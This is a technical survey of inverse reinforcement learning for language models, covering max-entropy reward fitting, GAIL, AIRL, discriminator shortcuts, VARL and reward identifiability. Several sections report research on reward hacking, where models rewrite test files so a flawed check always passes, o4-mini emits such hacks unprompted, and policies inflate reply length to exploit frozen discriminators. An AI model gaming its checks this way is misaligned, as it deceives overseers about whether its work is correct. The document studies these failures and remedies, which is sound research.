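$$\nabla_\phi\log Z(x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\,\frac{\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

Putting the pieces together gives

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y'\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

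The first average raises the reward of expert outputs, and the second lowers the reward of the policy's outputs. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the update is proportional to the expert's feature averages minus the policy's, which is the gradient that Ziebart and colleagues used. The update does not depend on whether an output is correct, so it lowers the reward of the policy's correct answers as well as its wrong ones, unless the expert gives the same answers often enough to offset the decrease.

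### Alternating between reward and policy

The second average in the gradient needs samples from $\pi^*$, which changes whenever the reward changes. Ziebart and colleagues could calculate the corresponding average because their road network had only about 300,000 segments. For text this is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ different strings of 50 tokens. The practical answer is to keep a policy in training that stays close to $\pi^*$. The algorithm in *Escaping the Verifier* repeats these steps:

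1. Draw a batch of $B$ prompts with their expert outputs $y_i^E$, and have the current policy write an output $y_i^P$ for each prompt.
2. Update the reward, with step size $\eta$:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\frac{\eta}{\beta B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x_i,y_i^E)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x_i,y_i^P)\Big).$$

3. Update the policy with GRPO, using $r_\phi$ as the reward and keeping the KL penalty.

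Replacing $\pi^*$ with the current policy is accurate only while the two stay close. If the policy lags behind changes in the reward, step 2 lowers the reward for outputs that an up-to-date policy would no longer produce, and fails to lower it for those that the new reward favours. One remedy is to weight each sample by its probability under the current reward's distribution, relative to its probability under the distribution it was drawn from. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes a version that draws half the samples from the policy and half from a rough model of the demonstrations, because an untrained policy rarely produces anything like the expert's behaviour.

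The alternating method is particularly attractive for models that reason before they answer. Demonstrations often contain only the expert's final answer, and the probability of that answer is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, of which there are too many to enumerate. Tang and colleagues used a lower bound instead of computing the sum. *Escaping the Verifier* avoids the sum by giving the reward network only the question and the answer, so reinforcement learning can favour any reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers.

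### One question with three answers

We return to the pump question and assume that only three answers are possible: "180 minutes", "3 hours" and "2 hours". The first two are correct. The expert writes "3 hours" nine times in ten and mistakenly writes "2 hours" the other time. We set $\beta=1$ and make the reward a separate number for each answer, without using a network to compute it.

At the start all three rewards are zero, so $\pi^*$ equals the reference. The gradient for each answer is then its expert frequency minus its reference probability: $-0.3$ for "180 minutes", $+0.4$ for "3 hours" and $-0.1$ for "2 hours". One step of size 1 changes the probabilities of the best policy from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18. The process stops when they equal the expert's frequencies. Setting $\pi^*$ equal to the expert's distribution $p_E$ in the exponential formula gives the rewards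 at that point:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

| Answer | Correct? | Reference probability | Expert frequency | Ratio | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "180 minutes" | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| "3 hours" | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| "2 hours" | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The constant can be any number, because adding the same amount to all three rewards leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. It also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

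The correct answer "180 minutes" gets a lower reward than the wrong answer "2 hours". The fitted reward measures how much more often the expert gives an answer than the reference does, and relative to the reference, the expert avoids "180 minutes" more strongly than "2 hours". A verifier that handled units properly would pass both correct answers and fail the wrong one.

The rewards also depend on the developer's choice of reference. If a better reference wrote "2 hours" only 5% of the time, the same demonstrations would give that wrong answer a reward of $\log(0.1/0.05)=+0.69$, and training would make the policy repeat the expert's slip more often. If SFT had already made the reference match the expert's frequencies exactly, all three ratios would be 1 and the rewards would be equal.

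Training a policy to the optimum at $\beta=1$ reproduces the expert's frequencies, including the 10% of wrong answers, just as SFT with unlimited data would. The results can differ from SFT if the developer changes $\beta$ after fitting the reward. For example, fitting at $\beta=1$ and training at $\beta=0.5$ squares each ratio of expert to reference probability. The policy then gives "3 hours" 93% of the time, "180 minutes" 5% and "2 hours" 3%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 97% because the answer that the expert favours most strongly over the reference is correct. If that answer had been wrong, lowering $\beta$ would have amplified the error instead.

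Real datasets rarely record how often an expert would give each answer. Most prompts have one demonstration, so the observed frequency is 1 for that output and 0 for every other. If each answer had its own reward parameter, training would widen the gap between the demonstrated output's reward and the others without limit. A network shares its weights across prompts, which limits this gap, and developers can limit it further by stopping early or penalising large rewards. The finite rewards therefore depend on these choices as well as on the demonstrations.

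### GAIL and the classifier

A developer can also obtain the reward from a classifier. Let a *discriminator* $D(y)$ estimate the probability that an answer came from the expert, when half of the answers shown to it come from the expert and half from the policy. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_E}\big[\log D(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big].$$

For a single answer, the derivative with respect to $D$ is $p_E/D-\pi/(1-D)$. It is zero at

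$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

If the policy is still the reference, $D^*$ is 0.29 for "180 minutes", 0.70 for "3 hours" and 0.33 for "2 hours". The log-odds of these values are

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)}=\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

or $-0.92$, $0.85$ and $-0.69$, the same as the fitted rewards.

In principle, one well-trained classifier between expert and reference outputs supplies the whole reward, without alternating between classifier and policy updates. In practice, the quality of the estimate depends on how much the two sets overlap. If a classifier can separate nearly all expert outputs from nearly all reference outputs by, say, their layout, learning what distinguishes a good answer from a mediocre one would barely improve its accuracy. Once a policy has copied the layout, the classifier has to use other differences to separate the policy's new samples from expert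 outputs.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the classifier and the policy together. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to avoid training a new policy for every candidate reward. They first proved that fitting an unrestricted reward to the expert, then training a policy on it with an entropy bonus, produces a policy that visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert. In this argument the reward is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty on each mismatch just large enough to remove it. The $-0.92$ for "180 minutes" can be read the same way, as the penalty that lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.2.

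Exact matching is a bad target with limited data, since it forbids every action that happens not to appear in the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty on the reward that turns exact matching into a softer goal. The policy now minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert, a measure of how well the best possible classifier could tell the two apart. GAIL approaches this goal in a loop:

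1. Run the policy to collect states and actions.
2. Take one gradient step that improves the discriminator at separating them from the expert's.
3. Take one limited step that improves the policy, with $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward.

The reward in step 3 differs from the log-odds but ranks answers the same way. In the example it gives 0.34, 1.20 and 0.41.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from experts they had trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the most difficult, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried, while direct imitation never got above 60% of the expert's performance. But direct imitation needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator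 as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward, so it didn't reduce computation.

### The flat discriminator

As GAIL's policy $\pi$ approaches the expert's $p_E$, $D^*$ approaches 0.5 for every answer, and the signal that trained the policy disappears. The middle column below uses the policy after the example's single gradient step, and the last column previews AIRL, a different method.

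| Answer | $D^*$ at the reference | $D^*$ after one step | $D^*$ when the policy matches the expert | AIRL's $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "180 minutes" | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −1.61 |
| "3 hours" | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| "2 hours" | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 | −2.30 |

If a developer saved this final discriminator to check later answers, it would score "3 hours" and "2 hours" equally. This doesn't harm the policy, since any drift away from the expert would make the discriminator informative again. But as Fu and colleagues point out, it makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) similarly doesn't fully class GAIL as IRL, because GAIL doesn't recover the reward function. A real discriminator may never score all answers equally, but its rankings would reflect the last differences between the policy and the expert, which may be trivial.

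When the policy matches the expert, the two averages in the likelihood gradient cancel and the updates stop, but the learned rewards stay at $-0.92$, $0.85$ and $-0.69$. These rewards compare the expert with a fixed reference, while GAIL's discriminator compares the expert with the current policy.

The practical version of the algorithm in *Escaping the Verifier* is closer to GAIL. Its basic critic is a language model that reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". Once the policy is as good as the expert, the critic can do no better than guessing, so the policy's rewards become noise. *Escaping the Verifier* reports that this made training unstable, so RARO's critic compares two answers at a time.

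### How AIRL tries to keep a reward

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, changes the form of the discriminator so that something useful remains at the end. The policy's probability of its own action is available, so AIRL puts it directly into the formula and trains only a function $f$:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The log-odds are then $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which serve as the policy's reward. The second term is an entropy bonus, because it is larger for choices the policy makes less often. When the policy matches the expert and $D=0.5$ everywhere, $e^f$ must equal $\pi$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability. The log-odds are zero everywhere at that point, but $f$ still ranks the answers.

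The two surviving rewards in the example rank the correct answer "180 minutes" differently. AIRL's $f$ puts it above the wrong answer "2 hours" because the expert writes it more often, while the likelihood method's $r$ puts it below because the expert writes it so much less often than the reference does. Up to a constant, $f=r+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at $\beta=1$, so optimising $f$ with an entropy bonus gives the same policy as optimising $r$ with a penalty for leaving the reference. Swapping the rewards between these two objectives, or using either reward as a score on its own, gives a different result.

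Remembering how probable each of the expert's actions was still adds little to imitation, since SFT fits the same quantity. To extract something more general, AIRL splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The network $g$ is meant to represent the reward, while $h$ represents how promising each state is. A small corridor shows why this might work. It runs from square A through square B to an exit, the true reward is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma=0.9$. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the best achievable total is 1 from the exit, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. For this task $f$ equals the *advantage*, which is the best total achievable with a given move minus the best total achievable with any move. Moving from A to B has an advantage of $0+0.9\times0.9-0.81=0$,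 and waiting at A has an advantage of $0+0.9\times0.81-0.81=-0.081$.

So $f$ is zero for every correct move and negative for all others, which shows the route but not the goal. Splitting $f$ puts the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in $h$ and leaves 0, 0 and 1 in $g$. If someone later walls off square B and opens another passage, the old $f$ still scores moving to B highest. But $g$ is still 1 at the exit, so a new policy trained on it can find the new way out.

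Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant in environments where actions have predictable results and that reward depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result. In small random environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when $g$ could depend only on the state, but learned a version of the advantage when $g$ could also depend on the action.

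The restriction can lower performance, because a reward that takes only the state as input can't penalise an action for its own sake. On a simulated running task where the expert scored 1,811, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted $g$ and 892 with a state-only one. The drop in score was much smaller on the other three tasks Fu and colleagues tried.

For text, the same restriction excludes almost nothing. The state is all the text so far, including the token the model has just written, so a state-only reward can express any preference about tokens. The proof also requires chains of linked states to join every pair of states, where two states are linked if some earlier state can lead to either of them in one step. In text, a passage's only predecessor is the same passage without its last token, so links join only passages that differ in their final token, and no chain connects passages of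 different lengths. AIRL's guarantee of a reusable reward therefore doesn't cover a language model that treats its whole preceding text as the state.

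## Choosing what the reward is trained to tell apart

The reward fitted to the pump question followed the expert's habits rather than correctness. Whole solutions differ in many more ways than three short answers do, including length, layout and wording, and a discriminator can use any of these differences. The developer influences which ones it uses by choosing the examples, the features the discriminator sees, and any verifier kept in the reward.

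### What separates expert text from model text

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove a general form of the pump result. Suppose a discriminator learns to score positive examples, drawn from a distribution $\tau$, above negative examples, drawn from a distribution $q$. If it can represent any score, the best one is

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

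where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Correctness raises this score only to the extent that it is more common among the positives than among the negatives.

Suppose 95% of expert solutions and 70% of model solutions are correct. Suppose also that 90% of expert solutions and 10% of model solutions end with a line that begins "Answer:". If the two properties are independent, the best scores are as follows.

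| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the "Answer:" line | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| Without it | −1.89 | −3.99 |

A wrong solution with the line scores higher than a right one without it. A classifier that uses only the line identifies the source 90% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one that uses only correctness. Using both would change the first classifier's confidence but none of its classifications, so a network that has learned to detect the line gains little from also learning arithmetic.

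Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*. *DynaCF* (2026) lists the usual ones in reward models: length, formatting, verbosity, expressions of confidence and template-like phrases.

A more capable discriminator doesn't necessarily help. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure* (2026) found this in fake-news detection. In the collection it audits, no publisher has both true and false articles, so a classifier can score well by recognising the publisher's style. A pretrained transformer recognised style more precisely than a simple linear model, and it lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of ranking quality) when style stopped predicting truth. The missing data were true and false articles from the same publisher. For the pump question, a developer could create the equivalent by changing "3 hours" to "2 hours" in a demonstration, which gives a wrong solution in the expert's own style.

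### Choosing the examples

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, argue against the obvious choice of expert outputs as positives and model outputs as negatives, because the discriminator may mainly detect which source wrote a text. They instead take positives from a model after SFT on the demonstrations and negatives from the same model before SFT. Both sets then come from one model family, which removes many irrelevant differences between them.

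The drawback is that the score now favours whatever SFT changed, including any mistakes it introduced. By the formula above, its target is $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before SFT. A developer with both models can calculate this ratio directly, so a separate discriminator is worth training only if it generalises better than the ratio.

The negatives also go out of date as the policy changes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that reads the full text of both models' replies. When they froze the discriminator before training the policy, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator on the policy's latest replies, training stayed stable for thousands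 of steps.

When a discriminator trains only on the latest replies, any fault that is briefly absent from them also disappears from its training data. Ma and colleagues therefore drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while still training the policy only on fresh replies. Average scores from language-model judges were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with the method of Chi and colleagues. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. These gains in judged chat quality are small, and neither experiment tested whether a discriminator can recognise correct answers.

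### Choosing the features

A developer can also hide shortcuts from the discriminator by showing it only a summary of each output. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduces every reply to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. Its method, PARED, fits a simple classifier to these numbers, their squares and their products, so a developer can see what raises the reward. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1 replies written for either adults or children, and each audience had its own classifier.

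The classifiers separated the two sources well, scoring a random GPT-5.1 reply above a random GPT-OSS-20B reply 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the classifiers picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B replies, a judge preferred the pick to a random alternative in only 54% of decided cases for adults and 63% for children. Telling two sources apart differs from ranking the outputs of one source, although the 16 replies were also fairly similar, which left little to choose between.

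Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could trace a failure to the positive weight the classifiers gave to length. When they froze the classifiers and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through SFT, its average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. By the end of training, the policy's replies usually scored higher than the expert's. Refitting the classifiers during training kept replies near 648 tokens, and the win rate against the original model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% when the classifiers were frozen.

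Removing length from the features worked about as well. Without length, the frozen classifiers gave a win rate of 83.7% and the refitted ones 84.6%. This remedy is simpler, but it works only if someone suspects the right feature.

A feature can also bring in knowledge that the demonstrations didn't supply. Two of PARED's eight features are quality scores from another model. Wiliński and colleagues trained the original Qwen model on the average of those two scores, with no classifier, and got a win rate of 72.4%, against 72.1% for PARED from the same starting point. Starting from SFT, PARED did better than the average on Qwen (85.8% against 73.8%) but worse on a Gemma model (61.8% against 75.9%). So how much the demonstrations contributed to the reward varied a good deal between models.

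### Multiplying a discriminator by a verifier

Where a program can check part of what matters, the discriminator doesn't have to carry the whole reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a verifier for correctness and a discriminator for qualities that no program can check. Their method is called VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. Its reward is

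$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)\,D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. The *feature map* $\phi$ turns the output into whatever the discriminator sees, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration. The policy trains on this reward with GRPO, and the discriminator keeps training on the policy's new outputs.

The average reward is then a product of two quantities:

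$$\mathbb{E}[R]=P(\text{pass})\times\mathbb{E}[D\mid\text{pass}].$$

An output that fails the verifier gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator's score matters only for outputs that pass, so Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on those. It never has to separate human work from obviously broken work. The developer also doesn't have to choose a weight to balance the two rewards.

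Adding $v$ and $D$ would give up this priority. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 20% of the time and score $D=0.6$, while cheating always passes but scores $D=0.02$. The sum averages 0.80 for honest attempts and 1.02 for cheating, so training on it favours cheating. Training on the product favours honest attempts, which average 0.12 compared with 0.02 for cheating. Damani and colleagues compared the two forms and found little difference in bug fixing, but the product did much better in a task with a flawed verifier.

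The product also limits which discriminator score is suitable. With the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, a passing output with $D=0.2$ would get $-1.39$, less than the 0 for failing, so the policy would be penalized for being correct. The probability $D$ avoids this because it is always between 0 and 1, which also keeps any single reward from becoming very large. If the policy's passing outputs match the demonstrations, $D$ is 0.5 for all of them. The reward is then half the verifier's result, so the policy can keep learning to pass. In GAIL, the reward would give the policy nothing more to learn from at that point.

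### Three experiments with VARL

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks that put the demonstrations to different uses.

| | Bug fixing | Story writing | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT |
| Training examples | 22,000 human fixes to Python programs | 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit | 15,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 10% cheat |
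| Check | Unit tests | A language model prefers the story to a human one | Tests that the policy can rewrite |
| What the discriminator sees | Problem, faulty program and fixed program | A short description of the story | The solution file and the test file |
| Result with VARL | Accuracy rises from 50% to 65% | Win rate rises from 2% to 22% | True accuracy rises from 20% to 60% |

Human programmers usually change as little code as they can when fixing a bug. Damani and colleagues tested models on 500 faulty programs and measured the size of each edit by counting the tokens inserted or deleted. They prompted every model to correct the code without rewriting it. The model trained on unit tests alone was about as accurate as VARL, but it rewrote programs from scratch despite the instruction. VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones. SFT also produced small edits, but they often failed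 to fix the bug.

For story writing, the check is itself a model's judgment. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each story with a human one. For the final test, Damani and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.5, on 200 prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean parity with the human stories, so 22% is far below that. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL but narrowed the range of stories. More than half of the judge-trained stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in genre, tone, pacing and similar features.

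In the Countdown-Code task, a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example 2, 29 and 54 to reach 56. It returns a solution file and a test file, and should leave the test file unchanged. The training reward comes from running the solution against the returned test file, so a model can earn the reward by rewriting the test to always pass. Damani and colleagues also ran each solution against the original test to measure true accuracy, and counted the gap between the two results as hacking.

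Policies trained on the flawed check after SFT hacked in more than 96% of cases. With VARL, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy was close to that of a policy trained on the original test. Hacking began to spread around the 30th step of VARL training, then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator classified them as the policy's work and so lowered their reward. The discriminator could do this only because the feature map included the test file.

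A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking at any of the strengths tested, up to $\beta=0.01$. A rough calculation shows that the penalty was too small to outweigh the reward. If the reference policy hacks 1% of the time, a policy that always hacks, in the same ways as the reference, has a KL divergence from it of $\log 100\approx4.6$. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is about 0.05, while the reward for passing is 1.

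### Removing the verifier

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone. This comparison is the most relevant to whether a learned reward can replace a verifier, because a developer with demonstrations and no verifier would also have only the learned score to train on.

In bug fixing, the policy kept its edits small but its accuracy did not improve. In Countdown-Code, it rarely hacked, but its arithmetic did not get meaningfully better. In story writing, its win rate rose only slightly. Damani and colleagues infer that the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. They argue that if correctness had been easy to learn, the discriminator would have acted as a verifier and accuracy would have gone up.

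In principle, the demonstrations contained enough information to tell correct fixes from wrong ones. If every human fix is correct, a wrong fix has probability zero under the expert's distribution, and the best possible discriminator would score it 0. But to score fixes this way, a network has to work out what a program does on inputs it hasn't seen, whereas it can detect a large edit by comparing two texts. The "Answer:" line was likewise easier to detect than whether the arithmetic was correct.

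Part of the failure may come from how the discriminator was trained. To stop it from overpowering the policy, it was updated only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%. A discriminator that can reach 80% by judging style alone gets no further training until the policy's style improves. The discriminator was also a copy of the policy's starting model, so it was no better able to judge code than the policy. A stronger discriminator, or one trained for longer, might have learned more about correctness.

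The result also doesn't hold for every method, since RARO raised accuracy with a critic alone. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a policy that is hard to tell from the expert is as accurate as the expert.

A partial verifier may be available even for tasks that seem to have none. For example, a program could check that every case cited in a legal opinion exists, and multiply the result by a discriminator's score. An opinion with an invented citation would then earn no reward, but the discriminator would still have to judge the legal argument, where correctness is again only implicit in the reward.

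### What VARL needed in order to work

The feature map mattered a lot in story writing. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each, and the discriminator read only this description. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the judge's reward was lower.

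The descriptions removed that shortcut, but they include judgments such as whether a story is coherent or clichéd. Some of what the discriminator learned about quality may therefore come from the model that wrote the descriptions, as with PARED's helpfulness scores. For bug fixing and Countdown-Code, the feature map removed only the policy's reasoning, which the human fixes lack.

Training also needed several measures to keep it stable. The discriminator trained alone for 20 steps before the policy started training. After that, half of its negative examples were recent outputs and half came from the whole of training so far, so that the discriminator would still detect earlier faults. These measures and the 80% limit reduced the instability but, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge, did not eliminate it.

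All three policies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each task had at least 15,000 demonstrations. It is still unknown whether the method works for much larger models, or with a few hundred expert examples.

### Faults in the demonstrations

A discriminator treats everything in the demonstrations, including the faults, as expert behaviour. In Countdown-Code, 10% of the demonstrations contain hacks, so the low hacking rate under VARL needs explanation.

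If the discriminator separates outputs only by whether they hack, the best possible one is $D^*=p_E/(p_E+\pi)$. When 10% of the demonstrations hack and 96% of the policy's passing outputs do, a hack scores $0.10/(0.10+0.96)=0.09$ and an honest solution scores $0.90/(0.90+0.04)=0.96$, so the reward strongly discourages hacking. If only 1% of the policy's passing outputs hack, a hack scores $0.10/(0.10+0.01)=0.91$ and an honest solution scores 0.48. The reward then favours hacking until the policy hacks as often as the demonstrations do.

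Damani and colleagues' explanation therefore accounts for the fall from a high rate but not for a final rate of 1%. Perhaps the real discriminator never learned such fine differences in frequency, or the policy produced too few hacks late in training for GRPO to reinforce them. Either way, a developer can't count on the trained policy having fewer faults than the demonstrations.

Faulty demonstrations can also do harm before any discriminator is involved. For *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, who created the task, collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept those that passed the flawed check. This filter could not remove successful hacks, which pass the check by definition, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions were hacks. O4-mini had produced them without being prompted to, sometimes when it could not find a solution.

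Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly on the flawed check. When Khalifa and colleagues gave the other models SFT on the filtered solutions before this training, most of them learned to hack too, though to very different degrees. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The demonstrations also influenced the kind of hack. The Qwen model rewrote the test, whereas a model that had discovered hacking without SFT changed the target number.

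The proportion of bad examples also mattered. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the 2,000 demonstrations were hacks, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were.

The most effective remedy that Khalifa and colleagues tried was to remove every hack from the demonstrations before SFT. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy. This required an exact check of each demonstration, but only once, before training began. Without a program to do this, experts would have to read the demonstrations, or at least a random sample to estimate how many are faulty.

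## What the demonstrations leave undetermined

Even with better features and an unlimited supply of perfect demonstrations, many reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. A fitted reward is one of these functions, so a developer can rely on its scores only where the others would agree with it or where there is another reason to prefer it.

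### From the zero reward to the general case

If the reward is zero for everything, all behaviour earns the same total, so any behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this case and a less obvious one, a reward that is positive for whatever the expert does and zero for everything else. In a task with a fixed number of steps, a reward of 1 for each of the expert's actions makes the expert optimal, but it only lists what the expert did.

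A general treatment comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the behaviour of an expert whose reward is $R$, and let $R^*$ be the expert's actual reward. With unlimited data, a method can at best find some $R$ for which $f(R)=f(R^*)$. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

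$$f(R)=f(R^*)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R)=g(R^*).$$

Whether this holds depends on how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. An *optimal* expert always takes an action that leads to the highest possible total reward. If such an expert always answers the pump question with "3 hours", rewards of 1 for "3 hours", 0.9 for "180 minutes" and 0 for "2 hours" would explain it. Swapping the rewards for "180 minutes" and "2 hours" would explain it equally well, so the demonstrations show which answer is best but not how the others rank.

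A *noisily rational* expert, as in maximum entropy IRL, takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. The frequencies of the expert's answers therefore measure how much the answers differ in value, which is why the fitted rewards in the earlier pump example were unique up to a constant. These frequencies also rule out a reward of zero everywhere, unless the expert writes exactly like the reference policy.

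Cao and colleagues count what remains open. If a task has $n$ states with $k$ actions in each, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of $nk$ numbers. The expert's probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, and one number per state stays free. The pump question, treated as one state with three possible answers, had one free constant. In general the free number is the state's value $v(s)$, the total (including an entropy bonus) that the expert can expect from that state on. For any choice of $v$, exactly one reward explains the expert's policy $\pi$:

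$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expert's noise level, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. The demonstrations therefore don't show how much of an action's value to the expert comes from its immediate reward and how much comes from what it leads to.

### Potential shaping

The terms in $v$ are an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every state and changes the reward for each step to

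$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, all the added terms cancel except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the total reward of every path from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The best path therefore stays the best, and the gaps between paths don't change. This also holds from any later state, so neither an optimal nor a noisily rational expert would act differently at any point.

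Suppose a solution to the pump question has three steps and only the last earns a reward. With $\gamma=1$ and potentials of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, shaping gives the following rewards.

| Step | Original reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 900 by 5 to get 180 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Convert 180 minutes to 3 hours | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Write the final answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
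| Total | 1 | | | 1 |

The original reward gives all the credit to the final answer and the shaped reward gives half of it to the division, but no demonstration can show which reward is correct.

Shaping can even make a wrong step score higher than a right one. Suppose a solver converts 180 minutes to 2 hours, and the potential after this mistake is 0.9. Then the three shaped rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and $-0.9$. The total is 0, as it should be for a wrong answer, but the wrong conversion earns 0.4, while the correct one earned 0.2. Any method that trains on scores for single tokens or steps has to deal with this.

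For complete answers, only the shift of $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains undetermined, where $s_0$ is the prompt. This shift cancels in GRPO, but it rules out a fixed pass mark. A score of 0.8 could mean a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another, whereas a pass from a verifier means the same thing for every question.

Other changes to the reward affect the behaviour of one kind of expert but not the other. The last column of the table below covers the best policy under the objective with a KL penalty. It matches the column before it because that policy has the same exponential form as a noisily rational expert's.

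| Change to the reward | Optimal expert | Noisily rational expert | Best policy with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same | Same |
| Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average | Same | Same | Same |
| Doubling every reward | Same | Different | Different |
| Lowering the reward of an action that was already not the best | Same | Different | Different |

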